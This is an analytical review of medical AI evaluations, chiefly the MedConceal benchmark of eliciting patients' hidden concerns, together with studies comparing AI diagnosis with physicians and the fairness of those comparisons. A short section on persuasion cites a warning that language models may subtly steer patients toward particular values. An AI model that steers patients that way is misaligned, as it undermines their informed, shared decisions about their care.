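| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 0.333 | 0.337 | 0.99 | 6.0 | 3.04 |
| Doctor-R1 | 8 | 0.150 | 0.347 | 0.43 | 6.9 | 3.00 |
| Doctor-R1 | 20 | 0.427 | 0.437 | 0.98 | 11.2 | 3.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 0.077 | 0.087 | 0.88 | 5.0 | 3.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 0.126 | 0.140 | 0.90 | 8.5 | 3.05 |
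| Qwen-3.5-9B | 8 | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.47 | 6.3 | 3.00 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 20 | 0.073 | 0.073 | 1.00 | 8.6 | 3.05 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 8 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 1.00 | 5.5 | 3.00 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 20 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 1.00 | 6.4 | 3.00 |

The human clinicians succeeded in 128 of the 300 cases. In conversations of similar length, the best AI system was Claude, with 88 successes. The difference in success rates is about 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.060 to 0.203), so chance is unlikely to explain it. With 20 turns, Doctor-R1 rose from 45 successes to 128, matching the humans, though its successes took about four turns longer on average.

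Claude gained much less from the extra turns. When it succeeded in the eight-turn setting, the patient revealed the concern on about the second turn, compared with about the fourth for the humans. Another 12 turns raised the number of patients who revealed the concern only from 94 to 101, so Claude seems to have drawn out the concern early or not at all.

### Success mostly follows revealing

In the 20-turn setting, the five AI systems almost always addressed the primary concern once a patient revealed it. Converting the rates into cases gives 308 conversations in which patients revealed the concern, and the systems addressed it in 300 of them (97%). OpenBioLLM, the weakest system, addressed the concern every time a patient revealed it, but patients did so in only 12 conversations.

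The human clinicians also lead because patients revealed the primary concern to them more often, in 146 cases compared with 94 for Claude, in conversations of about the same length. Once patients had revealed the concern, Claude addressed it slightly more often than the humans did. If the humans had addressed it at Claude's rate, they would have succeeded in about 137 cases instead of 128.

Doctor-R1 looks like an exception at eight turns, where it addressed only 45 of the 104 concerns that patients revealed. It probably ran out of turns, because addressing a concern appears to take at least three, too many for a concern revealed after turn five. With 20 turns, Doctor-R1 addressed 128 of 131 concerns.

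The delays suggest that the addressing gate rejected almost nothing. If three turns is the minimum, an average of 3.04 means that very few successes took longer. The averages for the five systems at 20 turns add up to about 12 turns beyond the minimum across all 300 successes, so at least 288 successes came on the first turn the rules allowed. At least 85 of the human clinicians' 128 successes also came on that turn. Some clinicians may have needed longer because they wrote shorter replies.

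Language models may respond very well to a worry once they know about it, or the gate may be so easy to pass that it doesn't separate good responses from mediocre ones. The gate's design gives some support to the second explanation. Unlike the model that decides when a concern opens, the addressing model does not measure how far the clinician's words overlap with the concern, and the turn evaluator apparently never receives the concern's description. After the bus driver has talked about his father's death, a clinician might earn enough credit with three fluent turns about strokes and how to take the tablets, without returning to the bleeding.

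The blind audit of the simulator's record covered only human clinicians, so it cannot show whether the gate credits the AI systems' more general replies too easily.

### Evidence that responding is harder than it looks

In real clinics, doctors often learn of an obstacle but don't adapt the care plan to it. The residents whose VA patients carried hidden recorders did so for only 59% of the obstacles that came up. Adapting the plan is a stricter standard than MedConceal's, but 59% is still far below MedConceal's 97%.

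AI systems can also detect a problem without addressing it. *MedRedFlag* collected more than 1,100 health questions from Reddit that rest on a false premise, so a good answer has to correct the premise instead of answering the question as asked. Leading models often failed to correct the premise even when they had detected the problem.

Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, ran a small experiment on patients' preferences with four models, including two from MedConceal, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model received a cancer case and a heart case, each with a statement of what the patient valued, such as quality of life over length of life. Every model acknowledged the patient's values every time, but the recommendations moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a scale from 1 to 5 for how aggressive the treatment was. For GPT-5.2 and Claude, a quarter of the preferences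 expected to move the recommendation in a particular direction did not do so.

The experiment had only two cases, the models rated the aggressiveness of their own advice, and nobody established how much the advice should have changed. It still shows why a test of whether a clinician resolves a concern has to examine the plan, because a clinician can mention the patient's worry throughout a reply without changing the recommendation.

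MedConceal's intervention score is therefore mainly a second measure of elicitation. In the reruns with altered settings, raising the reveal threshold alone cut Doctor-R1's successes from 45 to seven. The task is also harder in one way, because the clinician must get the patient to reveal the concern while already holding a plan. Four of the five AI systems had much lower reveal rates here than in the eight-turn confirmation task. Claude's fell from 0.522 to 0.313 and OpenBioLLM's from 0.520 to 0.013, while the humans' fell only from 0.558 to 0.487.

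Having a plan to recommend may have led the AI systems to ask fewer questions. But the intervention rate counts only the primary concern, which may be harder to draw out than the others. In the eight-turn run, the simulator also blocked many of Qwen's turns for reciting the benchmark's categories. Only 0.6% of its turns did this in the 20-turn run, and Qwen still succeeded in just 22 cases.

### Equal totals on different cases

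Doctor-R1 at 20 turns and the human clinicians each succeeded in 128 cases. Both succeeded in 63 cases, each succeeded in 65 where the other failed, and both failed in 107.

The clinician, Doctor-R1 or both succeeded in 193 cases (64%). Two independent attempts that each succeed 42.7% of the time would produce at least one success in 67% of cases, so the overlap is about what chance would give. The result therefore doesn't show that clinicians and Doctor-R1 have complementary strengths or would do well as a team. Each case had only one attempt by a clinician and one by Doctor-R1, and a second clinician or a second run of Doctor-R1 might also have succeeded on a different set of cases.

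The clinicians' behavior in each group is more informative. Han and colleagues used the turn evaluator's labels to calculate the share of turns that probed for concerns and the share that gave reassurance or instructions about the plan.

| Who succeeded | Clinician | Turns that probed | Turns of reassurance or plan | Average length in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (63 cases) | Humans | 16.8% | 32.1% | 7.2 |
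| Both (63 cases) | Doctor-R1 | 10.7% | 61.4% | 11.2 |
| Humans only (65 cases) | Humans | 19.2% | 33.2% | 7.9 |
| Humans only (65 cases) | Doctor-R1 | 0.8% | 89.4% | 19.3 |
| Doctor-R1 only (65 cases) | Humans | 6.0% | 42.9% | 8.8 |
| Doctor-R1 only (65 cases) | Doctor-R1 | 12.6% | 60.2% | 11.2 |
| Neither (107 cases) | Humans | 5.7% | 55.3% | 8.7 |
| Neither (107 cases) | Doctor-R1 | 1.3% | 89.8% | 18.5 |

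In the cases that only the humans solved, Doctor-R1 took more than 19 turns and spent nearly 90% of them reassuring the patient or explaining the plan. Han and colleagues call this failure "prescribe-before-probing".

Failed AI conversations ran to the limit, which lowers the share of turns spent probing. Multiplying each share by the average conversation length gives a rough count of probing turns. In successful conversations, human and AI clinicians probed between 1.2 and 1.5 times. In failed ones, the humans probed about 0.5 times and Doctor-R1 between 0.15 and 0.25 times. Both probed less when they failed, so one good question may account for most of the difference between success and failure.

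The analysis is partly circular because the same evaluator labels the probing turns and supplies the scores that open the gate, and one of those scores is for inviting the patient to voice worries. The simulator therefore has a built-in link between probing and success. The table is still informative because it shows how rarely Doctor-R1 probed, even with plenty of turns left.

### The patient on the island

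In one of the cases that only the human solved, the patient had a knee injury and lived on a remote island. The clinician could see the injury and the target plan but not the cost of travel or the difficulty of getting to a specialist.

Doctor-R1 recommended an orthopedic evaluation from the start, and access never came up. Its turns would have scored well for explaining why the evaluation mattered and for giving concrete steps. But its advice about the knee shared few words with the patient's concern about fares and distance, and did not invite the patient to mention it, so the evidence for revealing the concern stayed too low however long the conversation went on.

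The human clinician asked, learned about the cost and travel, and suggested telehealth. The two doctors who saw James differed in the same way. An orthopedic evaluation was reasonable medical advice for the knee, but this patient could not easily follow it.

A real patient might have interrupted to say that the nearest orthopedist was a ferry ride away. Some patients in the large VA project did volunteer obstacles that nobody had asked about. A simulated patient who waits for the right question therefore probably makes prescribing before asking seem somewhat more damaging than it is.

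### Why an AI system might advise first

Doctor-R1's training is one possible explanation. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a system practices and receives rewards for good behavior. After each turn, an evaluator scored it on eight qualities, including simple and reassuring language, clear next steps, and questions that helped to assess urgency. A final reward depended on whether the diagnosis was correct.

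Training therefore rewarded questions mainly for leading to a diagnosis. In MedConceal's intervention task, the clinician already has the plan, so a system trained this way may have little left to ask about, but it has still learned to provide reassurance and next steps. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing the rewards.

Other chatbots share this habit with Doctor-R1. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025) compared how 17 therapists and a group of chatbots from May 2024 answered the same scripted messages from people in distress. On average, therapists asked for more detail 6.6 times and made 3.0 suggestions, while chatbots asked 3.4 times and made 7.4 suggestions. Chatbots also offered reassurance 1.6 times, compared with 0.2 for therapists.

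Newer models still give advice before gathering information when a problem sounds harmless. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues gave three models four scripted openings, such as a misspelled message about vomiting and possible food poisoning (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*). In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The other three replies were to a patient who wrote that his chest hurt, and all three began with emergency warnings and questions.

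A short instruction to ask first reduced the 9 to zero, but it did not get the models to ask the right question. In a second version of the vomiting case, the simulated patient gave medical information only when asked. The decisive fact was that the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose. The diabetes came up before the script disclosed the missed dose in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it.

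Diabetes is a clinical fact, not a hidden concern, and Hua and colleagues ran each combination only once. Their result still complicates the advice to probe before prescribing, which Han and colleagues draw from the paired cases. A developer can change the order of a conversation with a few lines of text, but the system must also notice what to ask about.

### Empathy scores and outcomes

Han and colleagues also scored how the clinicians talked. An LLM judge read each whole conversation and scored several qualities as 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (clear and effective). In the intervention task, these included empathy, rationale (explaining why the plan is needed) and actionability (giving steps the patient can take). The categories draw on research into how clinicians help patients keep to a treatment, but the definitions are the benchmark's own. None of these scores counts towards whether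 the clinician succeeded.

The table uses the 20-turn AI conversations. In the eight-turn results, the readability and words per turn of Claude, GPT-5.2 and Doctor-R1 are identical to three decimals in both tasks. The conversations were different, so some of those entries are probably copying errors.

| System | Empathy | Rationale | Actionability | Words per turn | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
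| Humans | 1.44 | 1.72 | 1.16 | 30 | 0.427 |
| Doctor-R1 | 1.97 | 1.83 | 1.72 | 48 | 0.427 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.79 | 70 | 0.333 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.98 | 1.99 | 1.88 | 63 | 0.126 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 1.97 | 1.95 | 1.84 | 76 | 0.073 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 1.90 | 1.64 | 1.29 | 53 | 0.040 |

Every AI system scored well above the humans for empathy, and all but OpenBioLLM beat them on rationale. GPT-5.2 had the best scores for rationale and actionability but resolved the concern in about one case in eight. OpenBioLLM asked the largest share of open questions in its first five turns, at 54%, and did worst of all. An open question such as "How are you feeling about this?" may not lead the patient to mention a worry about the ferry.

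The AI systems' empathy scores barely differ, ranging from 1.90 to 2.00, while success ranges from 0.040 to 0.427. Because the judge gives almost every AI conversation full marks, its scores can't show which conversations helped. *EmplifAI* (2026), which introduced a set of Japanese medical dialogues, reported a similar problem. Its LLM judge gave near-perfect ratings to dialogues written by an OpenAI model, but crowd workers did not agree that they were perfect. For most of the other models, the judge's ratings correlated with the crowd workers' ratings. The judge was least informative at the top of the scale, where MedConceal's AI scores are.

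Length may account for part of the AI systems' advantage. *Empathy AI in healthcare* reports that longer responses tend to be rated more compassionate, and the AI systems wrote about 1.5 to 2.5 times as many words per turn as the humans. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites one study that found LLM judges prefer longer answers and another that found no such preference.

But people who read the replies also tend to find AI systems warmer, so the higher scores are not just a quirk of the judge. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* pooled 13 studies of ChatGPT and found that it was rated about two points higher than healthcare professionals for empathy on a ten-point scale. The raters in those studies worked from text and stood in for the patients. MedConceal shows that an impression of warmth may reveal little about whether the patient ever disclosed what was wrong.

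Some comforting remarks may make treatment less likely. *Reassurance through normalization inadvertently suppresses treatment* (Lawal, Chew and Amir, 2026) reports 14 online studies. In one, 400 people were asked to imagine a friend who sees a doctor about menopause symptoms. When the doctor first said that the symptoms were normal, participants were 0.81 points less inclined toward medication on a seven-point scale. They inferred that the doctor thought treatment unnecessary. In a separate survey of 210 primary care doctors and gynecologists, 43% chose such a remark for their own reply, and only 9% of those expected it to discourage treatment.

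These choices were hypothetical and concerned conditions that are not life-threatening. Telling patients that their symptoms are normal is also different from acknowledging their distress, but a judge could easily give credit for both. Better reassurance begins with finding out what the worry is. *Patient-centered consultations for persons with musculoskeletal conditions* describes gathering information as one of four components of reassurance, along with building a relationship, general comfort and explanation.

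### Is it good care or persuasion?

The intervention task instructs clinicians to guide the patient toward a specific treatment and away from an alternative. Human clinicians could end the session early only if the patient accepted the treatment. Han and colleagues group the judged qualities under "sender persuasive strategies". A critic could say that the task measures salesmanship, and that a good doctor sometimes ends a conversation by agreeing with the patient.

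Han and colleagues chose a single target so they could study communication separately from medical planning. If every clinician proposed a different plan, a failure might result from a poor plan or poor communication, and someone would have to judge the medical merits of thousands of plans. The target also has some authority because it comes from a thread in which a physician responded.

The scoring is less one-sided than the instructions. One of the ten scores rewards clinicians for inviting patients' preferences and sharing the decision with them. The published definition of success requires only that the concern be addressed, so a clinician can succeed even if the patient still says no afterwards.

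Han and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the task can penalize a reasonable alternative. For example, if a clinician redirects a patient who cannot afford the emergency department to urgent care, which is cheaper, and the patient agrees, the case can still fail because the target plan was the emergency department. How this happens is unclear, because the published equations never compare the clinician's plan with the target. The most likely reason is that one score depends on explaining why the target plan is needed, and a clinician who recommends a different plan may not earn it.

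Whether urgent care is good enough depends on the symptoms. It would usually be the better plan for a sprained wrist, but going there with crushing chest pain could be fatal. Scoring every departure from the target the same way ignores this difference.

The single target probably distorts the results more for some types of concern than for others. If a man refuses insulin because he thinks it causes blindness, correcting the belief and moving him toward treatment is ordinary good care. When the obstacle is practical, the clinician often has to change the plan, as with the telehealth appointment for the islander or the cheaper inhaler for James. The hardest cases involve values. A woman with advanced cancer might decline another round of chemotherapy because she wants to spend the time at home. The clinician shouldn't treat her preference as a barrier to remove, even if a physician in the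 original thread recommended treatment. MedConceal deliberately includes conversations about prognosis and the end of life, where such preferences are common.

The usual answer to this problem is shared decision-making, in which the plan has to account for both the clinician's medical evidence and the patient's values and preferences. Basu cites a warning that language models might interfere with this process by subtly steering patients toward particular values. In his own experiment, the models' defaults differed. When patients stated no preference, GPT-5.2's recommendations averaged 3.5 on the five-point scale of aggressiveness and Claude's averaged 2.0. MedConceal cannot detect such steering because it gives every clinician the plan in advance.

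Han and colleagues suggest that future work evaluate shared decision-making and allow for several acceptable plans. Such a test could list the acceptable plans for each case beforehand and count an informed refusal as a good outcome where refusing is reasonable. It would also need to check whether the final plan fits the concern the patient disclosed, which the present score does not measure.

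## What makes a comparison with human clinicians fair

Doctor-R1 and the human clinicians each resolved the primary concern in 128 of MedConceal's 300 intervention cases. But Doctor-R1 had up to 20 turns and no time limit, while the clinicians had ten minutes and took about eight turns. Whether that counts as a tie depends on what the comparison is for. To learn which is the better interviewer, a researcher should test both under the same conditions. A hospital deciding whether to use the software needs to know how the program and a doctor perform under their own working conditions, which differ.

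No test makes every condition equal for AI agents and clinicians, so it helps to ask which side each difference put at a disadvantage. A disadvantage for the losing side may explain why it lost, whereas the result is stronger than it looks if the winning side won despite one.

### What each side had in MedConceal

| Condition | Human clinicians | AI systems | Probably favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The visible chart and, for intervention, the patient's preference and the target plan | The same | Neither, unless a model had seen the original thread |
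| Medium | Typed chat with optional voice input | Text | AI systems |
| Time | Ten minutes with a visible countdown | No clock | AI systems |
| Turns | 8.2 on average | 8 in one setting, up to 20 in the other | AI systems in the longer setting |
| End of an intervention session | The patient accepts the plan or time runs out | The turns run out or, in the longer setting, the concern is addressed | AI systems |
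| Reporting findings | Filling in a form by hand | Generating a list after the conversation | AI systems |
| Scoring | Shared simulator and judge | The same | Neither by design |

The most basic requirement is that the agent and the clinicians have the same information, and comparisons with existing medical records often fail it. *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Kather, 2026) describes MIRA, an AI agent that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. Its 574 cases come from hospital records. The doctors who originally treated these patients had met them, and some of what they learned never reached the record, so it would be unfair to grade MIRA against their decisions alone. Kather's team therefore had other physicians work through cases under MIRA's constraints. One group consisted of four board-certified physicians and the other had mixed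 seniority, so the comparison also shows whether the result depends on the physicians' experience.

Physicians can also have more information than the AI. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested Google's medical AI system AMIE with real patients, and the physicians could read the transcript of AMIE's interview.

Instructions can give away part of the answer. Clinicians in MedConceal were told through the interface that each patient had several hidden concerns, and were asked to uncover as many as possible and to probe broadly instead of going deep on one issue. Doctors in ordinary practice get no such warning. The internists in the Weiner study didn't get one either, and students who had been forewarned outperformed them. The reveal rate for MedConceal's clinicians is therefore probably higher than it would be in ordinary practice.

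A fair comparison requires giving the AI systems the same hints as the clinicians. Han and colleagues describe the comparison as matched on the information that both sides could observe. Many of Qwen's turns included the benchmark's category names, so its prompt probably contained them, but the rest of the wording may still have differed. Small differences in wording could matter a great deal. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, a short instruction to ask questions first stopped models from giving advice in their opening reply.

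The clinicians' instructions for intervention also differed from the way Han and colleagues scored them. Clinicians could end a session once the patient accepted the treatment, but acceptance did not count as success, so a clinician could reasonably stop when a patient agreed early and still fail the case. An AI system in the 20-turn setting kept going until it succeeded or ran out of turns. Counting how many of the clinicians' failures ended in acceptance would show whether this difference affected the results.

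Motivation is harder to equalize. The clinicians knew that the patient was software and that nobody would suffer if they missed something, so some may have made less effort than they would in a clinic. But they were told to behave as they would in professional practice, and they averaged only about four conversations each, so fatigue was probably not a serious problem.

### Equal turns but unequal time

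Han and colleagues treat the eight-turn setting as the fair comparison between humans and AI systems. Both get the same number of turns, but a turn can be one short question or a long paragraph.

In the confirmation task, the clinicians wrote about 190 words per conversation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 550 in eight turns. A person typing 40 words a minute would need nearly 14 minutes to type 550 words, even without stopping to think or read the patient's answers. The clinicians had ten minutes in total, so most of them could not have typed that much, though voice input would have helped anyone who used it.

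A longer turn can include sympathy, a question about the patient's worries, an explanation of the treatment and advice on when to seek help, and the turn evaluator scores each of these separately. The clinicians also often spent their first turns on greetings and building rapport, while the AI systems went more directly to the task. Greetings may well help with a real patient, but a turn spent on one takes up an eighth of an eight-turn conversation.

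These differences mostly favored the AI systems, so they cannot explain why the clinicians led on intervention at eight turns. The clinicians might have led by more if they could have spoken to the patient normally.

### Why the verdict changes with length

A human and an AI system attempted every case, so Han and colleagues could compare them case by case. For intervention success they used McNemar's test, which ignores the cases in which both succeeded or both failed. Let *b* be the number of cases that only the humans solved and *c* the number that only the AI system solved. Then

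difference in success rates = (*b* − *c*) / 300.

If the two sides were equally good, each of the *b* + *c* split cases would be like a coin toss. Against Claude at eight turns, *b* − *c* was 40, and the width of the published confidence interval implies a split of roughly 83 to 43. A fair coin would split that unevenly less than once in a thousand tries. Against Doctor-R1 in the 20-turn setting, the split was 65 to 65.

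The reveal rates for the primary concern follow the same pattern. At eight turns, the humans' lead over the best AI system had a 95% confidence interval of 0.100 to 0.247, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In the 20-turn setting, the humans led Doctor-R1 by 0.050, with an interval of −0.027 to +0.127. These data are compatible with the humans being nearly 13 percentage points ahead or about three points behind, so they don't show that the two were equal.

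In the confirmation task, three AI systems overtook the humans on reveal rate with extra turns. The humans' one clear remaining advantage was the accuracy of what they wrote down. Averaged over cases, their fine precision was 0.788, compared with 0.663 for the best AI system in the longer setting (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.080 to 0.169).

The tests also add evidence that patients told the clinicians more than they told Claude at about eight turns. When Claude wrote the findings for both sides, the 95% confidence interval for the clinicians' advantage in fine recall was 0.101 to 0.167.

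The statistics warrant caution. Han and colleagues report statistical tests only for the measures on which humans beat the best AI system, so the tests don't give a balanced comparison. They also treat the 300 cases as independent observations, although most clinicians handled more than one case. Each AI system ran only once per setting, and reruns with altered settings showed that some scores are unstable.

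In the longer setting, the AI systems could take more turns than any clinician had time for. At the clinicians' pace of at most about 73 seconds per turn, 20 turns would take up to about 24 minutes. Clinicians' successes came on turn 7.1 on average, just before the typical conversation ended, so some clinicians may have run out of time.

There is still a good argument for comparing clinicians with an agent that gets more turns. A clinician's time is scarce and expensive, while ten more turns of software cost very little. In practice, there would be little reason to limit Doctor-R1 to eight turns just because human doctors are busy. If a program can use the extra turns to find out what is worrying a patient, a test that stops it at eight leaves out one of its main advantages.

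But the patient's time is limited too. In the 20-turn setting, Doctor-R1 averaged 15.5 turns and about 740 words per conversation, compared with 8.2 turns and 250 words for a human clinician. A real patient would have to read all of that and write about 15 replies, perhaps while in pain or at work. MedConceal's simulated patient never gets bored, leaves the chat or starts answering "fine" to everything, so the AI system loses nothing by taking extra turns.

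The eight-turn result is the better measure of skill in a short consultation. The longer result is relevant to a different use, such as an interview that patients complete at home before an appointment. To support that use, a benchmark would need simulated patients who sometimes give up, at a rate based on how often real people do. Han and colleagues plot the AI systems' results turn by turn but show the human result only as a flat line at its final level. Publishing the human curve would let readers compare the clinicians with the AI systems at any length they consider reasonable.

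### Who the clinicians were

Han and colleagues selected the 159 clinicians using Prolific's filters for job role and fluency in English. Participants declare their own job roles. The eligible roles included many medical specialties, as well as podiatrist and genetic counselor, although neither of those two appears among the reported roles.

The participants were 31 years old on average, with ages from 20 to 71. Hardly anyone qualifies as a doctor by 20, so at least one participant was probably a student or gave the wrong age or job. In about 65% of the survey answers, participants reported one to five years of experience in their current role. Another 7% of answers came from trainees or people with less than a year.

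The background figures don't all describe the same group. The breakdown by sex covers 113 people, and the percentages for role and country fit that number too, so little is known about the other 46 of the 159 clinicians. The percentages for experience cannot come from 159 people or fewer, but they fit 205 answers, which suggests that some clinicians filled in the survey more than once.

Of the 113 clinicians, about 42% were general medical doctors without a specialty, 15% were family physicians and 11% worked in emergency medicine. None were gastroenterologists, although 40 of the cases are in gastroenterology, and there was one cardiologist for 22 cardiology cases. This mismatch is a less serious problem here than it would be in a test of diagnosis, because a family doctor should be able to find out that a patient is afraid of a colonoscopy. A specialist may still know better which fears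 to expect.

The largest group lived in Egypt (24%), followed by the United Kingdom (20%) and the United States (12%), and the rest lived in 20 other countries. A doctor who works in a public health system may not think to ask whether an American patient's insurance covers a scan, which a model trained on large amounts of American text may readily ask.

### What their results can stand for

Results did not differ much with experience, which is mildly reassuring because most of the doctors were young. But only about a tenth of the survey answers on experience were 11 to 20 years, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from seniority.

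First language mattered more. In the confirmation task, the gap in reveal rate between native and non-native English speakers was about five times the humans' overall lead over Claude at eight turns. The humans would have led Claude by 0.166 if all of them had been native speakers, and would have been slightly behind if none had. The overall comparison therefore depends on the mix of native and non-native speakers recruited through Prolific.

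The right figure depends on the patients. To compare an AI system with the doctors whom English-speaking patients in one city would see, the sample of clinicians should have the same mix of languages as those doctors. To compare interviewing skill, the best design would let each clinician work in their strongest language, with an equivalent patient. Native and non-native speakers did not differ reliably on intervention, which suggests that non-native speakers did not have a large general handicap.

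MedConceal's human reference is best read as the performance of early-career doctors, mostly generalists, who had ten minutes to chat in English with a patient they knew was simulated. It doesn't measure what specialists achieve with their own patients, or what a doctor can learn from a pause or a change of expression. It also isn't an upper limit on human performance. In the intervention task, patients revealed the primary concern to the human clinician in fewer than half the cases, and a group chosen for its communication skills might do much better.

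Beating this group would have shown that an AI system could outperform busy young doctors in a typed conversation, a medium that suits software. The clinicians instead did better on intervention at eight turns, which is more informative because they were under time pressure and had to type.

### Physicians in tests of diagnosis

Physicians have done worse than AI systems in several large comparisons that scored diagnosis or treatment plans. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a set of language models adapted for medical conversations. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), a blinded study, AMIE and primary care physicians consulted with trained patient actors by text chat, using 149 scenarios from Canada, the United Kingdom and India. Each case went to both AMIE and a physician in random order. AMIE diagnosed more accurately than the physicians. According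 to the paper, the study does not represent usual practice, even in telemedicine. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) kept the same basic design but let patients send images.

*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) tested care after the diagnosis. A newer version of AMIE and 21 primary care physicians from India and Canada handled 100 scenarios, each with three visits. The same actor played the patient throughout a scenario, once with AMIE and once with a physician, without knowing which was which. Specialists rated the plans, also without knowing whether AMIE or a physician had written them.

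At the first visit, the specialists judged 88% of AMIE's plans appropriate overall, compared with 74% of the physicians' plans. The difference was not significant at the later visits. AMIE's lead in precision was larger and more lasting, with treatment recommendations that were specific enough in 90% to 94% of cases, compared with 67% to 70% for the physicians. When specialists and actors rated ten aspects of how each side reasoned about treatment, about half the comparisons were ties. AMIE did better in a median of 42% and the physicians in 8%.

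This comparison is much fairer than most. The AI and the physicians could consult the same 627 clinical guidelines, and the raters were blinded. Some conditions helped the physicians. For example, the visits took place only a day or two apart, rather than the weeks or months described in the scenarios, so the physicians were less likely to forget the patient.

But even with access to the same guidelines, the physicians could not use them as easily as AMIE. Its planning component could take in about six full guidelines at once and aimed to finish within a minute, while a physician would have had to search through hundreds of pages. The guidelines were also British, and none of the physicians practiced in Britain. Several of the scores were for choosing, following or citing the right guideline. These scores are useful, but a doctor can treat a patient well without citing a guideline.

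Palepu and colleagues call AMIE's plans non-inferior to the physicians'. A non-inferiority test normally checks whether the new option could be worse by more than a margin set in advance. The tests they describe check for any difference, and failing to find one is weaker evidence of non-inferiority. The results still favor AMIE on most measures. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

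In many of the scenarios, the patient had several illnesses at once or did not share everything truthfully, so the actors sometimes withheld information, as MedConceal's patients do. However, the main results are grades of the plans, with no separate count of how often AMIE or a physician uncovered what the patient had withheld.

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026), a test of the commercial product Doctorina, makes a much less even comparison. Eight physicians in Poland, five specialists and three second-year residents, each questioned 30 simulated patients by text. Doctorina and four general-purpose models each handled all 150 cases. The general-purpose models' only instruction on how to behave was to pretend to be a doctor and consult a patient. In the table, the diagnosis column gives the percentage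 of cases with the correct main diagnosis, and the other two columns give reviewers' ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Correct main diagnosis | Choice of tests | Initial treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0 | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7 | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0 | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 70.7 | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.7 | 72.1 | 62.9 |
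| Physicians | 57.0 | 66.9 | 61.2 |

Nearly every unequal condition in this study put the physicians at a disadvantage. They completed all 30 cases in one session of about six hours, or about 12 minutes per case, including the time to write up the diagnosis, tests and treatment. They could not look anything up or ask a colleague. Resident physicians reviewed the answers, with a senior physician available for uncertain cases. The reviewers could see whether an answer came from Doctorina or a human.

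The simulated patient and Doctorina's AI doctor both ran on OpenAI's o3. Each copy may word things in ways that the other interprets easily, though nobody has tested whether this helped. It cannot be the main reason for the AI lead, because models from four other developers or generations also outscored the physicians on diagnosis.

Doctorina's lead also depended on which physician it was compared with. On the 30 cases each physician handled, the lead ranged from 6.7 percentage points (two cases) to 46.7 (14 cases), so a different eight physicians could have produced a noticeably different average. The published confidence interval for the average lead, 17.7 to 32.7 points, reflects uncertainty about the cases but not about the choice of physicians.

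Several of the researchers work for Doctorina, including a co-founder. The team also chose the main comparison after the study, because the records lacked the ranked list of three diagnoses that the original protocol required. Nkansah and colleagues disclose all this and limit their conclusion to unaided physicians under the study's conditions. Within those limits, the AI lead is too large and consistent to dismiss, but the 25-point gap probably overstates the difference in a normal clinic.

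Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, similarly reported in October that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The system simulates a panel of experts and works toward a diagnosis step by step. But generalists normally refer their most puzzling patients to specialists, so their unaided accuracy on such cases is a weak standard for comparison. A fairer comparison would let them look things up and ask someone who knows more, as they do at work.

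Across the wider literature, how AI systems compare with physicians also depends on the physicians' expertise. Nkansah and colleagues cite a 2025 review of 83 studies that found no detectable difference between AI systems and physicians overall, or between AI systems and non-experts, but found that AI systems did worse than expert physicians. The reviewers rated 76% of the studies as being at high risk of bias, and the models covered are much older than those in the Doctorina study.

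### Why AI leads on diagnosis and not clearly on hidden concerns

Studies that test diagnosis usually have more cooperative patients than MedConceal does. Doctorina's simulated patients were told to answer truthfully from a bank of facts, and the study did not score how well anyone drew information out. A clinician had to ask sensible medical questions and interpret the answers. In MedConceal, the patient withholds the important information until the clinician has earned it, so extensive medical knowledge helps only indirectly.

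Breadth of knowledge is probably the AI systems' greatest advantage. In the Doctorina study, physicians named the right disease in 64% of the simplest cases and 37% of the most complex, while Doctorina's accuracy stayed close to 80%. The most complex group had only 15 cases, so the true gap could be the same at every level. Still, a person working from memory may well struggle more with unusual diseases than a model does.

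Taking away reference materials does more harm in a test of diagnosis than in a test of finding hidden concerns. A textbook might have helped a Polish physician recognize a rare condition, but MedConceal's clinicians could not have learned from one that the patient with the injured knee lived on an island and could not easily reach a specialist.

The type of scoring also affects the results. Specialists who rate a written plan can reward detail, precise doses and references, which software produces quickly. MedConceal includes some scoring of this kind, and the AI systems scored higher there too, both for empathy and for explaining the plan. The humans led at eight turns on the measures that depend on what happened in the conversation. The two sets of results are therefore more consistent than the headlines suggest.

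Newer models might also be better at drawing out concerns, and the Doctorina study included models released well after those in MedConceal. But age probably isn't the whole explanation. The first version of AMIE beat physicians at diagnosis even though it ran on PaLM 2, which is much older than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google had trained AMIE specifically for diagnostic conversations, whereas none of MedConceal's five systems appears to have been trained to draw out hidden concerns.

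These studies differ in their tasks, models and physicians, so comparing their results cannot separate the effects of the three. A direct test would give the same clinicians and the same current models two tasks with each patient, such as working out why the patient's blood pressure is high and finding out why they stopped taking their tablets.

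## How far simulated patients behave like real ones

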